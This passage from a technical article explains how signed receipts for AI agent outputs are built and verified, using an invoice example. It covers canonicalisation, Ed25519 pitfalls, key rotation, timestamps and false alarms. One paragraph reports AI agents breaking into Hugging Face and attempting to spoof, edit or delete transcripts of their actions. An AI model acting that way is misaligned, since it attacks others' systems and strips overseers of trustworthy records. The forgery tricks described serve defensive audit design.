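    "receipt_id": "r-1042",
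    "input_hash": "sha256:<D3>",
    "output_hash": "sha256:<D8>",
    "canonicalization": "jcs-rfc8785",
    "issued_at": "2026-10-05T09:12:00Z",
    "issuer_id": "invoice-runtime-1"
  },
  "signature": {
    "alg": "EdDSA",
    "kid": "invoice-runtime-1",
    "sig": "<128 hexadecimal characters>"
  }
}
```

Farley's format requires the type, the time and the issuer. The other four payload fields were added for the invoice. The canonical payload is 330 bytes long. The runtime uses this canonical form only as the signing input and stores the payload as first written, so every verifier has to rebuild the canonical form.

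The label "jcs-rfc8785" comes from Sirkkavaara, who also requires verifiers to accept two other names for the same rule. A receipt without such labels can become ambiguous. Receipts in xkumakichi's draft have no field for the hash function or the version of the format. Until 19 June 2026, the draft only recommended SHA-256. The current revision requires it, but an earlier receipt does not show whether its signer used a different hash function. A company that adopts such a format should store the format's name and revision next to each receipt.

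The runtime should also read both items back from storage and run the whole check once. If the database has altered the line, the runtime still has the original and can store it properly.

### Two layers

The digest D8 covers the 50 bytes of the canonical invoice line, and the signature covers the 330 bytes of the canonical payload, which include D8.

If someone changes the stored total to 9.50, only the digest comparison fails, because the altered line's canonical digest is D11 instead of D8. If they also write D11 into the receipt, only the signature check fails.

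A programmer who mixes up the layers may sign only D8, leaving the rest of the receipt, including the request's digest and the date, unprotected against changes. Hashing the payload before signing it is a different mistake. One revision of Farley's draft required this hashing in one place and prohibited it in another.

### Contradictory rules in Farley's draft

In revision 01 of *Acta Signed Receipts*, which Farley posted on 25 April 2026, the signing and verification steps apply Ed25519 to the canonical payload itself. But a later passage, headed "Normative Clarification", requires the signature to cover the SHA-256 digest of that payload.

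The formulas of Ed25519 show why programs that follow different passages reject each other's receipts. The signer has a secret number s and a public key A = s·B, where B is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. To sign a message M, as Josefsson and Liusvaara specify in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (2017), he computes:

```
r = SHA-512(secret prefix || M)
R = r·B
k = SHA-512(R || A || M)
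S = r + k·s
```

The signature is R followed by S. The verifier computes k from his own copy of M and checks that S·B = R + k·A. A correctly generated signature passes because S·B = r·B + k·s·B.

Suppose the company's runtime follows the draft's signing steps, so its M is the 330-byte payload, while the auditor's program follows the draft's clarification, so its M is a 32-byte digest. The auditor's program then computes a different value, k′, and tests whether R + k·A equals R + k′·A. This holds only if k and k′ agree, which has a chance of about 1 in 2^252. The auditor's program therefore rejects an unaltered receipt, and the company's program would reject the auditor's receipts for the same reason. The cause can't be identified from the receipt, since both kinds have "EdDSA" as the algorithm and a signature of 128 characters.

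Sam Gardner reported the contradiction, and Farley removed the extra hash in revision 02, on 28 June. But the passage still wrongly defined the payload as the whole receipt without its signature. For the receipt above, that definition wraps the payload in another object, {"payload":…}, which adds 12 bytes.

| Rule | Revision | Signing input for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Signing steps | 01 and 02 | 330 bytes |
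| Clarification, with the extra hash | 01 | 32 bytes |
| Clarification, without the extra hash | 02 | 342 bytes |

Michael Msebenzi found this fault by writing an independent verifier and comparing its results with fixed bytes. Farley then checked the programs already in use and found that both remaining rules described real receipts. Some programs issue the *envelope* shown above and sign only the payload. Others issue an older *flat* shape, with all fields at the top level, and sign everything except the signature. Revision 03, of 29 August, keeps both shapes and gives each its own rule. A verifier can tell them apart because the signature member is an object in an envelope and a string in a flat receipt.

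A specification can help implementers find such faults early by publishing an example that includes the signing input. A programmer who has only the finished signature can tell that his program's result doesn't match, but he needs the 330 bytes of signing input to find the 12 bytes his program added.

### Ed25519 and Ed25519ph

The habit of hashing before signing comes from other signature algorithms. In *crypto/ed25519*, a request to the developers of the Go programming language, gmichelo (2020) gives RSA, DSA and ECDSA as examples and asks for a warning in the documentation that Ed25519 is different.

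Ed25519 has an official variant for hashed messages, Ed25519ph. It signs the SHA-512 digest of the message instead of the message itself, and it puts a fixed prefix before the data in both SHA-512 computations used in signing. A change to Go's own *crypto/ed25519* library shows that the prefix consists of the phrase "SigEd25519 no Ed25519 collisions" and two more bytes. The prefix is empty in ordinary Ed25519, so a signature made with one variant is invalid under the other, even with the same key and payload.

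A third method is to hash the payload and then sign the digest with ordinary Ed25519, as in Farley's first clarification. This isn't wrong in itself, and the e-mail encryption standard OpenPGP works this way, according to *Ed25519 and digest choices (issue 31)* (2021), a message on an IETF mailing list. But the signed digest doesn't identify the hash function that produced it, so the format must do so. Ed25519ph fixes the hash function, as Hamburg (2024) notes in *Do we have unsafe uses of Ed448 and Ed25519?*, so the format doesn't need to identify it separately.

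David Wong, who writes about cryptography, objects that hashing the message first removes Ed25519's resistance to collisions. Ordinary Ed25519 puts R or the secret prefix before the message when it hashes, and an attacker can't predict either value. Two messages with the same plain SHA-512 digest therefore don't help the attacker. If the signer hashes the message first, however, a signature on one of those messages is also valid for the other.

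For a receipt, this advantage applies only to the payload, because the signature covers the output only through D8. Ordinary Ed25519 is still the better choice, because more libraries agree on it and a 330-byte payload is short enough to sign directly. One entry type in Rekor, Sigstore's public log, accepts only Ed25519ph, but Farley's receipts can use another type, based on DSSE, that accepts ordinary Ed25519 signatures.

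### Why an HMAC can't settle a dispute

With an HMAC, anyone who can check a tag can also make one, because both take the same secret.

Suppose the company and its auditor share such a secret and later disagree about the invoice. The company shows a receipt containing D8, for 4.50, and the auditor shows one containing D11, for 9.50. Both tags are correct, and a court can't tell who made which receipt, even if it has the secret. If the company had used Ed25519, the auditor would have only the public key and couldn't have made a valid receipt.

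If the supplier and the bank also have the secret, any of four parties could have made a given tag, and an intruder who breaks into any of them can forge receipts. The company could share a different secret with each, but then every receipt would need three tags, and the bank couldn't use its tag to convince the supplier that a receipt is genuine. An HMAC is best kept for records that the same program writes and later checks.

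A format with "signature" in its name may use either an HMAC or a public-key signature. JSON Web Signature, by Jones and his co-authors, allows both and specifies the algorithm in the header. This allows a well-known attack on careless verifiers, in which the attacker labels a forged receipt as HMAC and computes its tag using the company's public key as the secret. A verifier who uses the trusted key with whatever algorithm the receipt specifies will compute the same tag and accept the forgery. To prevent this, the verifier should store the permitted algorithm with each trusted key and refuse any other.

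### The check, step by step

1. **Parse the receipt strictly.** Reject repeated names, invalid UTF-8 and missing or malformed fields. For his own format, Chueayen even requires the verifier to check that the list of policies is in order before he looks at the signature.
2. **Obtain the key from a trust anchor.** The receipt's key identifier says which key to look for, and the verifier's own records supply the key and its algorithm.
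3. **Rebuild the signing input.** For the invoice, this means canonicalising the payload to get 330 bytes.
4. **Verify the signature** over those bytes.
5. **Recompute the output's digest.** Read the copy in hand, apply the canonicalisation rule named in the receipt, and hash the result.
6. **Compare** the whole digest with the signed one.

The verifier checks the signature before the output because the receipt supplies both the expected digest and the canonicalisation rule. Until the verifier has checked the signature, anyone could have written them.

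### Why the key must come from elsewhere

Some receipts contain a public key. An employee who wants to hide a change from 4.50 to 9.50 can write D11 into such a receipt, generate a new key pair, sign with the private key and insert the public key. The signature is valid under the key in the receipt, and the digests match. Farley calls such a signature "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance.

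Chueayen's receipts include the public key, but the verifier must confirm that it equals the one he already trusts. In the employee's version it doesn't. Farley forbids verifiers to use an embedded key unless an independent source authenticates it. He lists several places to get the key instead:

- a set of keys at a web address that a certificate or signed DNS record ties to the issuer;
- a *DID document*, which lists the keys of a decentralised identifier, a kind of name that its owner can prove control of;
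- a key in the verifier's own configuration;
- a standard address on the issuer's website, if the verifier can authenticate the domain.

This is Farley's order of preference. An auditor who distrusts the company has reason to put his own configuration first, since the company could replace the key on its website but not a copy he saved earlier. Farley also wants the verifier's program to report where the key came from, so that readers of the result can judge the source for themselves.

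The verifier can use the key identifier to find a key in his records, but he should rely only on the full key stored there, because two keys can have the same identifier. Farley recommends using the first 12 characters of the key in Base58, an encoding with 58 symbols. That is about 70 bits, so someone could generate two keys with the same identifier in roughly 2^35 attempts.

### A valid receipt and an unchecked output

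Steps 1 to 4 concern only the receipt. Like the function in Microsoft's lesson, they leave the copy in hand unchecked.

The published procedures make it easy to stop after step 4. xkumakichi's receipts have a resultHash field for the output's digest, but the verification steps in the draft only check signatures. If the database now contains 9.50, a program that follows all of these steps will still accept the receipt. A second signature by the caller doesn't change this, because xkumakichi doesn't require the caller to recompute the digest before signing. For many types of output, a verifier who also wants to check the digest has to ask the signer how to turn the output into bytes, because the draft doesn't specify it.

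Farley's procedure also ends with the signature, and he concludes that the receipt "is authentic and has not been tampered with", which is correct for the receipt. In his sample session, a verification program prints four lines, each marked "ok", for the signature, the issuer, the decision and the date. The receipt in that example contains no output digest, so there is nothing more to check. If the program printed the same lines for the invoice receipt, a hurried reader could easily take them as approval of the invoice in front of him.

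A verification function should therefore take the output as a required argument. If the caller has no output, the result shouldn't be a success.

### Four verdicts

A result of true or false isn't enough, because "false" could mean an altered invoice or a missing key. The verifier should report one of four verdicts and give the reason for any that is undecidable:

| Verdict | When to report it | Invoice example |
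|---|---|---|
| **Match** | The signature is valid under the trust anchor and the digests are equal | The database returns Python's 59-byte version, whose canonical form has the digest D8 |
| **Output changed** | The signature is valid but the digests differ | The stored total is 9.50, which gives D11 |
| **Receipt invalid** | The receipt is malformed, or the signature fails under the trusted key | Someone has also replaced D8 with D11 in the receipt |
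| **Undecidable: output missing** | The signature is valid but there is nothing to hash | Someone has deleted the database row |
| **Undecidable: key unknown** | No trust anchor has the key | The receipt names invoice-runtime-2, but the auditor has only the key for invoice-runtime-1 |
| **Undecidable: algorithm unsupported** | The verifier's program lacks the signature algorithm, hash function or canonicalisation rule | The signer used ML-DSA-65 |

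*Output changed* means this copy isn't the signed output. The verifier may have opened the wrong file. If someone did edit the output, the digests don't show who edited it or when.

Some stored outputs can't be canonicalised, for example a line with two `total` fields. If the receipt specifies JCS and the signature is valid, the verdict is still *output changed*, because a signer who followed the rules would have refused to sign that line. This assumes the signer used a strict parser.

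*Receipt invalid* takes priority over the digest comparison. If someone alters only the date in the receipt, the stored line still gives D8 and the receipt still contains D8, but the signature fails. This receipt is therefore no evidence that the company signed D8, though another copy may still be intact.

The case in the last row of the table is likely to become more common. ML-DSA-65 is a signature algorithm designed to resist quantum computers. Farley recommends it for new systems but requires verifiers to support only Ed25519, so a signer and a verifier can both follow his draft and still be incompatible. An ML-DSA-65 signature is 3,309 bytes long, and a program that expects 64 might treat it as malformed, so Farley forbids rejecting a signature for its length alone. Chueayen tells a verifier who doesn't know the algorithm to reject the receipt rather than guess. That is right for a program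 about to make a payment, but an auditor's report should still list the result as "algorithm unsupported", because an updated program may be able to verify the same receipt.

xkumakichi's format makes it harder to separate an invalid receipt from an unknown key, because its receipts don't say which key signed them. The verifier tries each suitable key in the signer's DID document. If none works, the receipt may be a forgery, or the signer may have used a key that is no longer listed. "Receipt invalid" is justified only if the verifier knows that he has tried every key the signer has used.

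The payment program must never treat an undecidable result as a match. It should pay only on a match and send everything else to a person. In Farley's envelope, the signature does not cover the key identifier. Someone who has put D11 into the receipt can also change the identifier, and the issuer's name in the payload, to invoice-runtime-9. The verdict then becomes "key unknown" instead of "receipt invalid". If the program let undecidable cases through, these edits would get the altered invoice paid.

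The verifier can keep the result as a record of its own:

```
{
  "receipt_hash": "sha256:<digest of the whole receipt>",
  "verdict": "output changed",
  "signature": "valid",
  "key_source": "verifier's configuration",
  "signed_digest": "sha256:<D8>",
  "computed_digest": "sha256:<D11>"
}
```

This record can't go inside the receipt, because adding anything to the signed payload would invalidate the signature. Farley's draft had a payload field that identified the verifier's program, but he removed it in August because the issuer signs before any verifier has seen the receipt. He suggests that the verifier sign a separate report that refers to the receipt by its hash.

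## Checking again after months or years

A company that keeps an output for ten years will replace databases, keys and programs in that time, and any of these changes can make a receipt impossible to check. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), an IETF standard for archives, mentions signed data that its owners must keep for 30 years or more.

### What has to survive

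Suppose that an auditor in 2036 wants to check the invoice receipt of 5 October 2026. He needs five things:

| If this is lost | Verdict | What may still help |
|---|---|---|
| The output | Undecidable: output missing | A copy from anyone, because D8 will show whether it is the right one |
| The receipt | None, as there is no signed digest to compare | The supplier's copy of the receipt |
| The public key from 2026 | Undecidable: key unknown | A copy that an outsider saved at the time |
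| The canonicalisation rule or its version | Undecidable: algorithm unsupported | Trying the likely rules |
| Software that applies the rule and checks the signature | Undecidable: algorithm unsupported | Writing a new program from the specification |

Trying several rules is legitimate. If JCS reproduces D8, the auditor can conclude that the output is unchanged. If no rule reproduces it, he still can't conclude that the output changed, since he may not have tried the right one. A program that silently assumes one rule will report a changed output whenever that rule fails to reproduce D8.

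Whether a receipt is valid can depend on the version of the specification, even when the receipt's bytes stay the same. Toraman left the hashes and signatures of his receipts unchanged between revisions 00 and 01, but made the rules for accepting them stricter. A receipt with an identifier longer than 128 characters could pass under revision 00, but a verifier following revision 01 must reject it as malformed. An auditor should therefore apply the revision that was current when the signer issued the receipt. The company can help by archiving the specification, the source code of a verifier and some test receipts. Chueayen publishes his test receipts on GitHub and Farley distributes his verifier through npm, so either could disappear without the company being able to prevent it.

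Retention rules can also damage a chain of receipts. All the programs Toraman describes require the complete chain, starting from its first receipt. If the company deletes everything older than seven years, the remaining receipts still verify individually, but nobody can verify them as a chain. Starting a new chain each year avoids this.

Some checks that make sense for a fresh receipt are wrong for an old one. Farley recommends rejecting a receipt older than 24 hours when somebody presents it as a current permission, but tells auditors to report the receipt's age without applying a limit. He doesn't make the same exception for policies. A verifier that checks the policy digest must compare it with the policy "currently in force", so every old receipt will look out of date once the company changes its policy. An auditor needs the policy that was in force in 2026, which the company must also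 have kept.

It is better to discover a loss while another copy exists. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes a monitoring program that periodically rechecks stored records and also keeps its reports as evidence.

### Why running the model again doesn't replace a lost output

If an output is lost, running the agent on the same invoice again often gives different bytes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The researchers ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting at which the program always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). They got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. All the runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 of the runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as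 "New York City".

The differences begin with rounding. On a computer, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1, so the order of the additions affects the result. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers, so an answer can depend on how busy the server was. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference decides which one the program picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

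When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations whose order of addition depended on the batch (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention), all 1,000 answers were identical. The lab also showed that the parallel processors in graphics chips, which many people blame, aren't the main cause of differing answers. These processors may finish their work in a different order each time, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result.

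Making answers repeatable slows down generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, so they can repeat an answer even at a temperature above 0, where the program picks tokens at random.

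Reproducing the output exactly in 2036 would still require the same model weights, prompt, tool results, settings and seed, and probably the same software versions and hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that changing the number or version of graphics chips can change the responses significantly, especially in models that reason at length before answering. A company that uses a model over the Internet controls few of these things, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by 2036.

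A rerun can still recover the signed output by luck, which the company can confirm by checking that the new line's canonical digest equals D8. In the Feynman test, the most common answer appeared 78 times in 1,000, so a single rerun would have at most about an 8% chance of reproducing any given answer. The chance is probably higher for a line as short as the invoice's. But a failed rerun is not evidence of tampering, because the agent may read 45.00 correctly the second time, and the stored 4.50 may still be exactly what it returned the first time.

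### Rotated, expired and leaked keys

Companies replace their signing keys from time to time, which limits the damage if one leaks. Farley suggests publishing each key with the dates between which it is valid. An expired key can still verify old receipts, so the auditor must compare those dates with the time of signing, not today's date. If the company publishes only its current key, anyone who didn't save the earlier keys can't tell whether receipts signed with them are valid.

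The time of signing is harder to establish than it looks. Suppose the following happens:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | The company starts signing with the key invoice-runtime-1 |
| 5 October 2026 | It signs the receipt for 4.50, which contains D8 |
| 31 December 2027 | It retires the key and switches to a new one |
| 14 March 2028 | A thief copies the old private key from a forgotten backup |
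| 2 April 2028 | The thief signs a receipt for 4500.00, which contains D12, and dates it 5 October 2026 |

In 2030 the auditor receives both receipts, each with its output. Both signatures are valid under the trust anchor, and each digest matches its output. The key's validity dates don't help, because the thief chose a date within them. As Chueayen puts it, a valid receipt shows that the signer signed the stated time, "not that signing occurred at that time". The auditor can't tell the two receipts apart using his format alone.

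If the auditor has no other evidence, he has to treat both as undecidable, along with everything else the company signed with that key over two years. Changing keys monthly would have limited the damage to one month. The company could have prevented the theft by destroying the private key the day it was retired, since checking old receipts requires only the public key.

Signing the old receipts again with the new key would show only that the company vouched for them in 2028. In Farley's format, it would also break the chain, because each link covers the previous receipt's signature.

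### Timestamps and logs as evidence of time

Somebody other than the signer has to confirm that the receipt existed before the leak. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, better known as RFC 3161, specify how to get this confirmation from a *time-stamping authority*:

1. The company hashes the complete receipt, including its signature, and sends the digest to the authority.
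2. The authority adds the current time and signs the digest and the time together.
3. The company stores the signed result, called a token, with the receipt.

The timestamping authority never sees the receipt. If the token for the genuine receipt is dated 09:13 on 5 October 2026, the receipt existed by then, and a thief who got the key in April 2028 can't have made it. The thief can get a token for a receipt he forges, but an honest authority will date it April 2028 or later. The auditor can therefore accept a receipt signed with the leaked key if its token predates the leak, but can't determine whether the others are genuine.

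The token must cover the whole receipt. A token for D8 alone would show that the output existed in 2026, but the thief could still sign a new receipt that pairs the output with a different request or approver.

A token establishes only the latest time the signer could have made the receipt, as he could have made it weeks before sending it. To establish the earliest time, the signer can include a value in the payload that nobody could have known before then, such as that morning's root hash from a public log.

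The date of the leak is often uncertain as well. If the company discovers the theft in June 2028, the auditor has to use the earliest date on which it could have happened. A dishonest company can exploit this to disown the October receipt by claiming that its key leaked in September 2026. A timestamp doesn't refute that claim, but it would help the auditor to know whether the company told anyone at the time, and why it kept using the key for another 15 months.

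A public append-only log can do the same job as a time-stamping authority. Farley describes submitting receipts to Rekor, Sigstore's log, which returns a signed time and a proof that the receipt is in the log. This shows that the receipt existed by that time, rather than "at a specific time" as Farley puts it. The verifier can check this "without trusting the receipt operator", but must trust Rekor's clock instead. Farley mentions a working proof of concept but no regular use.

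The IETF published the SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) architecture as RFC 9943 in June 2026. It provides for similar logs, called transparency services. Under Toraman's profile, the service must check both the receipt's own signature and the signature on the envelope around it, and must refuse the receipt if it can't find the key for either. A successful registration shows that the service had seen a valid signature. To show that the signature existed by a certain time, the auditor also needs to know when the registration happened, either from a signed time or from someone who saved the state of the log. Toraman says nobody has yet published a reproducible demonstration of registering his receipts with an outside service.

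Registering every receipt separately can be slow and expensive. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* suggests collecting routine records in a Merkle tree and submitting only the root, while submitting important records, such as human approvals, immediately. But if the company submits a root each midnight and its key leaks at noon, the auditor can't distinguish that morning's receipts from forgeries made in the afternoon. An intruder may also alter records before the root is submitted. The paper cites the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Investigators of that attack documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts of the agents' actions. An outside timestamp can expose such edits only if it predates them.

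### Renewing the evidence before a hash function fails

SHA-1 was once as widely used as SHA-256 is now. In February 2017, researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest, but the files had to begin with the same bytes. In January 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin removed that restriction by choosing two different beginnings and computing endings that made the digests equal. This is more useful to a dishonest signer, who can approve 4.50 in one file and 4500.00 in the other.

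NIST had already disallowed SHA-1 for new digital signatures, and in December 2022 it announced that users should stop using it altogether by the end of 2030. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* notes that NIST still approves SHA-256, but uses SHA-512 in its own examples as a precaution for long-term records.

Such collisions don't let an outsider replace an output that is already signed, but they make the age of a receipt important. If a company today presents a SHA-1 receipt dated 2012, it may have made the receipt last week, after preparing two outputs with the same hash so that it could choose between them. A sound timestamp from 2012 would rule that out by showing that the receipt existed before anyone is known to have been able to find such pairs.

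Timestamps also become less reliable over time, because the authority's certificate expires and its signature algorithm or hash function may weaken. Gondrom and colleagues therefore describe two ways to renew them.

*Timestamp renewal* is enough if only the authority's key, certificate or signature algorithm is at risk. The archive hashes the old token and gets a new token for that digest, so it doesn't need the output.

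*Hash-tree renewal* is necessary if the hash function that covers the archived data is weakening. A new token for the old token wouldn't help, because the old one identifies the output only by a digest that somebody may soon be able to imitate. The archive has to read the output again and hash it with a new function H:

```
h  = H(output)
ha = H(all earlier timestamps for this output)
h' = H(h || ha)
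```

It does the same for the receipt and gets a new token that covers both results. Programmers should be careful with the last line because the standard's numbered steps specify only concatenating h and ha, but the legend to its diagram specifies sorting them first. The two methods can give different digests. Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* documents a library that supports both kinds of renewal.

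For the invoice, the history might look like this:

| Year | Reason | New token covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | First timestamp | The output and the receipt |
| 2035 | The authority's certificate is about to expire | The token from 2026 |
| 2045 | SHA-256 is weakening | The output, the receipt and both earlier tokens, under a new hash function |

An auditor in 2050 first checks that the newest token, from 2045, is still valid. That token shows that the 2035 token already existed while SHA-256 was still safe. The 2035 token does the same for the 2026 token, and the 2026 token shows that the receipt existed while its signature could still be trusted. If the archive renews a token too late, this reasoning fails and no later token can repair it.

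The format can also hold certificates, trust anchors and notes on which algorithms were safe in which years. But no token covers these, so anyone who can edit the archive can change them. It is safer to store the company's public key and its dates of use in a file beside the receipt and have the first token cover that file too.

An algorithm can also be weak for years before anyone notices. Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two sets of timestamps, from different authorities that use different hash functions and signature algorithms.

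### Quantum computers and Ed25519

Ordinary computers can't feasibly work out the secret number s from an Ed25519 public key, A = s·B, but a large enough quantum computer could do so with Shor's algorithm. An attacker with such a computer would need only the public key to forge signed receipts with any date.

No comparable attack on SHA-256 is known. Grover's algorithm would reduce the work of finding a preimage from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which is still infeasible. Farley adds that the known quantum methods don't make collisions easier to find in practice.

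Switching to a new signature algorithm protects only new receipts. Chueayen warns that an attacker could still forge receipts under a key that the company used before the switch, which matters to anyone who keeps receipts for decades. As with a leaked key, the remedy is evidence that the old receipts existed before the attack became possible. But time-stamping authorities commonly sign with RSA or elliptic curves, which Shor's algorithm would also break. Before that attack becomes possible, the archive must therefore get new tokens from an authority that uses a quantum-resistant algorithm.

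The drafts differ in their support for quantum-resistant signatures. Farley recommends ML-DSA-65, which is quantum-resistant, and allows it in the same chain as Ed25519, so a company can switch without starting a new chain. Chueayen defines no quantum-resistant option, but the version number in his receipts determines the algorithm, so a later version can add one without renaming the fields. Toraman's format accepts only Ed25519 and would need a new version to support anything else. A company whose receipts must last for decades should prefer a format that allows ML-DSA-65, but it will still need timestamps, because a stronger algorithm doesn't protect against a stolen key.

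### Erasing an output but keeping its digest

Suppose Café Nord has a single owner, who asks the company to delete her data. The company erases the invoice line from its database and backups but keeps the receipt.

An auditor can still check the receipt's signature, timestamp and place in a chain without the output. But he can no longer find out from the company what it approved, so the verdict is "undecidable: output missing". If the owner has kept her own copy of the line, she can show it to him and get a match. Gondrom and colleagues point out that deleting one output doesn't affect the timestamps of others in the same hash tree. But the company can't carry out a hash-tree renewal for an output it no longer has, so a copy that matches D8 will prove less once SHA-256 weakens.

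The digest may also be personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, data about a person is personal if somebody could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Anyone who suspects that the company paid Café Nord can recover the invoice line from D8 in about two million guesses, so erasing the line but keeping D8 achieves little. For this reason, Chueayen requires companies to treat the hash of a request as "potentially personal data". A ten-page report is much harder to guess from its digest, but anyone who already has a copy can use the digest to confirm that the agent produced it.

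If the signer hashed the line with a random salt, the company can erase the salt along with the line so that nobody can test guesses against the hash. The owner would need copies of both the line and the salt to prove anything later. Companies that derive their salts from a master secret need a separate secret for each person, because Farley requires that erasing one person's secret not affect commitments about anyone else. Similarly, if a single HMAC key is used for all outputs, destroying it would make every digest uncheckable.

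The other fields are harder. If the receipt names the employee who approved the payment, the company can't remove the name without invalidating the signature. Toraman advises using meaningless identifiers instead. The company can keep a separate list of which identifier belongs to whom and delete a person's entry when necessary.

Nobody can delete an entry from an append-only log. Toraman's profile makes this more serious because it requires the company to submit the whole receipt rather than only a hash. He advises companies to decide what they may publish before they register anything. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* keeps sensitive content out of the log but leaves legal duties to delete data as an open question. For receipts about people, an RFC 3161 token is the safer choice, since the company can delete it together with the receipt. If the company wants a public log, it can submit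 the root of a Merkle tree with salted leaves, which reveals nothing to outsiders about any single receipt.

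## False alarms and false acceptances

A *false alarm* is a check that fails although nobody has tampered with the content. A *false acceptance* is a check that passes although the reader or the payment program gets something other than what the signer signed. Sahu warns that canonicalisation can cause both. A program that rebuilds the signed bytes differently from the signer rejects good receipts, and one that is more lenient than the signer may accept two different receipts as the same. Loosening the rules to reduce false alarms therefore risks causing false acceptances.

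### Common causes of false alarms

| Cause | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A program rewrote the JSON | The stored bytes differ, but the canonical forms are equal | Canonicalise before hashing, or keep the exact bytes |
| The verifier's program writes é as \u00e9 | Four extra bytes for each é | Use a JCS library |
| A program rounded 3.3000000000000003 to 3.3 | The canonical forms differ at the end of a number | Write amounts as strings |
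| A program wrote null for an absent field | "note":null and a comma add 12 bytes to the canonical line | Leave absent fields out |
| A file transfer converted the line endings | One extra byte per line | Transfer and read files as bytes |
| Someone redacted the copy after signing | A row of Xs in place of a name | Check the unredacted copy, or sign a second receipt for the redacted one |
| The verifier applied the rule for the wrong receipt shape | The signature fails on every receipt from that issuer | Determine the shape first |

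Some of these faults appear only with certain data. A program that escapes é will pass every test with English supplier names and then fail on Café Nord.

Misplaced nulls can also cause false alarms. In Farley's format, an outside authority can sign a claim that supports a decision. The claim's date is optional, but a claim without one must omit the date field. A program that sets the field to null instead rebuilds bytes that differ from the ones signed, and so rejects a genuine signature.

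Redaction changes the content, so the check should fail. The failure is a false alarm only if someone mistakes the redaction for tampering. A second receipt lets outsiders check the redacted copy, but only someone with both versions can tell whether the redaction removed anything else.

### Diagnosing a mismatch

Suppose the auditor wrote his verifier with Python's standard JSON library. It sorts the keys and removes the spaces but escapes the é, so it hashes 54 bytes and gets D13 instead of D8. It reports that the output has changed. The company still has the 50 bytes that its runtime hashed, so the auditor can look for the cause:

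1. **Check the receipt's signature alone.** It is valid. The receipt's payload contains only ASCII strings, which the auditor's program happens to canonicalise correctly. D8 is therefore the digest the company signed, and the problem lies in the output or in how the program turns it into bytes. If the signature had failed on every receipt from the company, he should have suspected the key or the receipt shape.
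2. **Compare the byte lengths.** The auditor first hashes the company's copy to confirm that it gives D8, because otherwise he would be comparing one unverified copy with another. The lengths are 50 and 54. Four extra bytes are what one escaped é would add.
3. **Find the first differing byte.** The first 41 bytes agree. Byte 42 is C3 in the company's copy and 5C, a backslash, in the auditor's.
4. **Canonicalise both copies with a JCS library.** Both give the same 50 bytes and the digest D8. The output is unchanged, and the auditor has to repair his program.
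5. **Compare the parsed values.** This step is unnecessary here. If the canonical forms had differed, it would have shown which field was responsible.

If someone had changed the total to 9.50, the canonical form would still be 50 bytes long, so equal lengths don't prove that the output is unchanged. The first difference would be at byte 25, where 34 becomes 39, and the last step would show totals of 4.5 and 9.5.

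Equal parsed values don't prove that a signed output is unchanged. Parsers discard repeated names and may round large integers, so two different texts can give the same values.

Without the company's copy, the auditor can't do a byte-by-byte comparison. He can still try likely changes, such as removing a final line break, and see whether one gives D8. A signed length narrows the search, and the size field in Farley's payload_digest could provide it.

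In a log of many receipts, the position of the failures is also a clue. Sahu requires a verifier to report where each failure occurred and forbids it to skip lines it can't parse, because chaining a log is meant to make inserted lines detectable.

### Why teams must not learn to ignore mismatches

A mismatch alone doesn't prove tampering. Nora Foundation points out that the recipient can't tell from a failed signature whether a document was altered or only reformatted. The digest doesn't show how much has changed either, since moving one space and changing the total both produce a value unrelated to the old one.

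Suppose the company checks 10,000 outputs a month and an export program reformats one in 200 of them. A verifier that compares exact bytes will raise 50 false alarms a month, or 600 a year. If an employee alters one invoice that year, it will be one of 601 mismatches. Staff who have already closed hundreds of cases as "export problem" will probably close this one too. If the employee knows this, he can re-indent the file when he changes the total, so that his case looks like the others.

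The staff should therefore close a case only when someone has reproduced the signed digest from the stored copy. A line that the export program only re-indented canonicalises to D8. The employee's line canonicalises to D11, so his case stays open. The company should also repair the export program rather than exclude its files from the check.

### Keys and names that lead to false acceptances

A programmer who leaves out the last step of Sahu's procedure could trust a key that came with the receipt. Her verifier first checks the signature with the key in the receipt, and compares that key with the trust anchor only in the last of six steps. She writes that a program without this step "verifies only that an adversary is internally consistent".

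Farley lets a program offer an option to accept embedded keys while its users move to a safer method. The option must be off by default, print a visible warning and disappear in a later release.

Repeated names in a receipt cause a different kind of false acceptance, because the verifier and the payment program may read different totals. Chueayen tells verifiers not to treat such a receipt as verifiable, since it has no single canonical payload.

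Here both programs have the same bytes but read them differently. Researchers have studied this kind of *parser disagreement* most closely in single sign-on.

### Signature wrapping

SAML is a standard that lets a company's login server tell other websites who a user is. The server puts the user's name in an XML element called an assertion, stores the assertion's digest in a second element called SignedInfo, and signs SignedInfo. SAML messages therefore have the same two layers as a receipt that contains an output's digest. The signed message usually reaches the website through the user's browser, where the user can edit it.

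In a *signature wrapping* attack, the user keeps the genuine assertion in the message and adds a forged one. The website's signature module verifies the genuine assertion, but the login module then reads the forged one.

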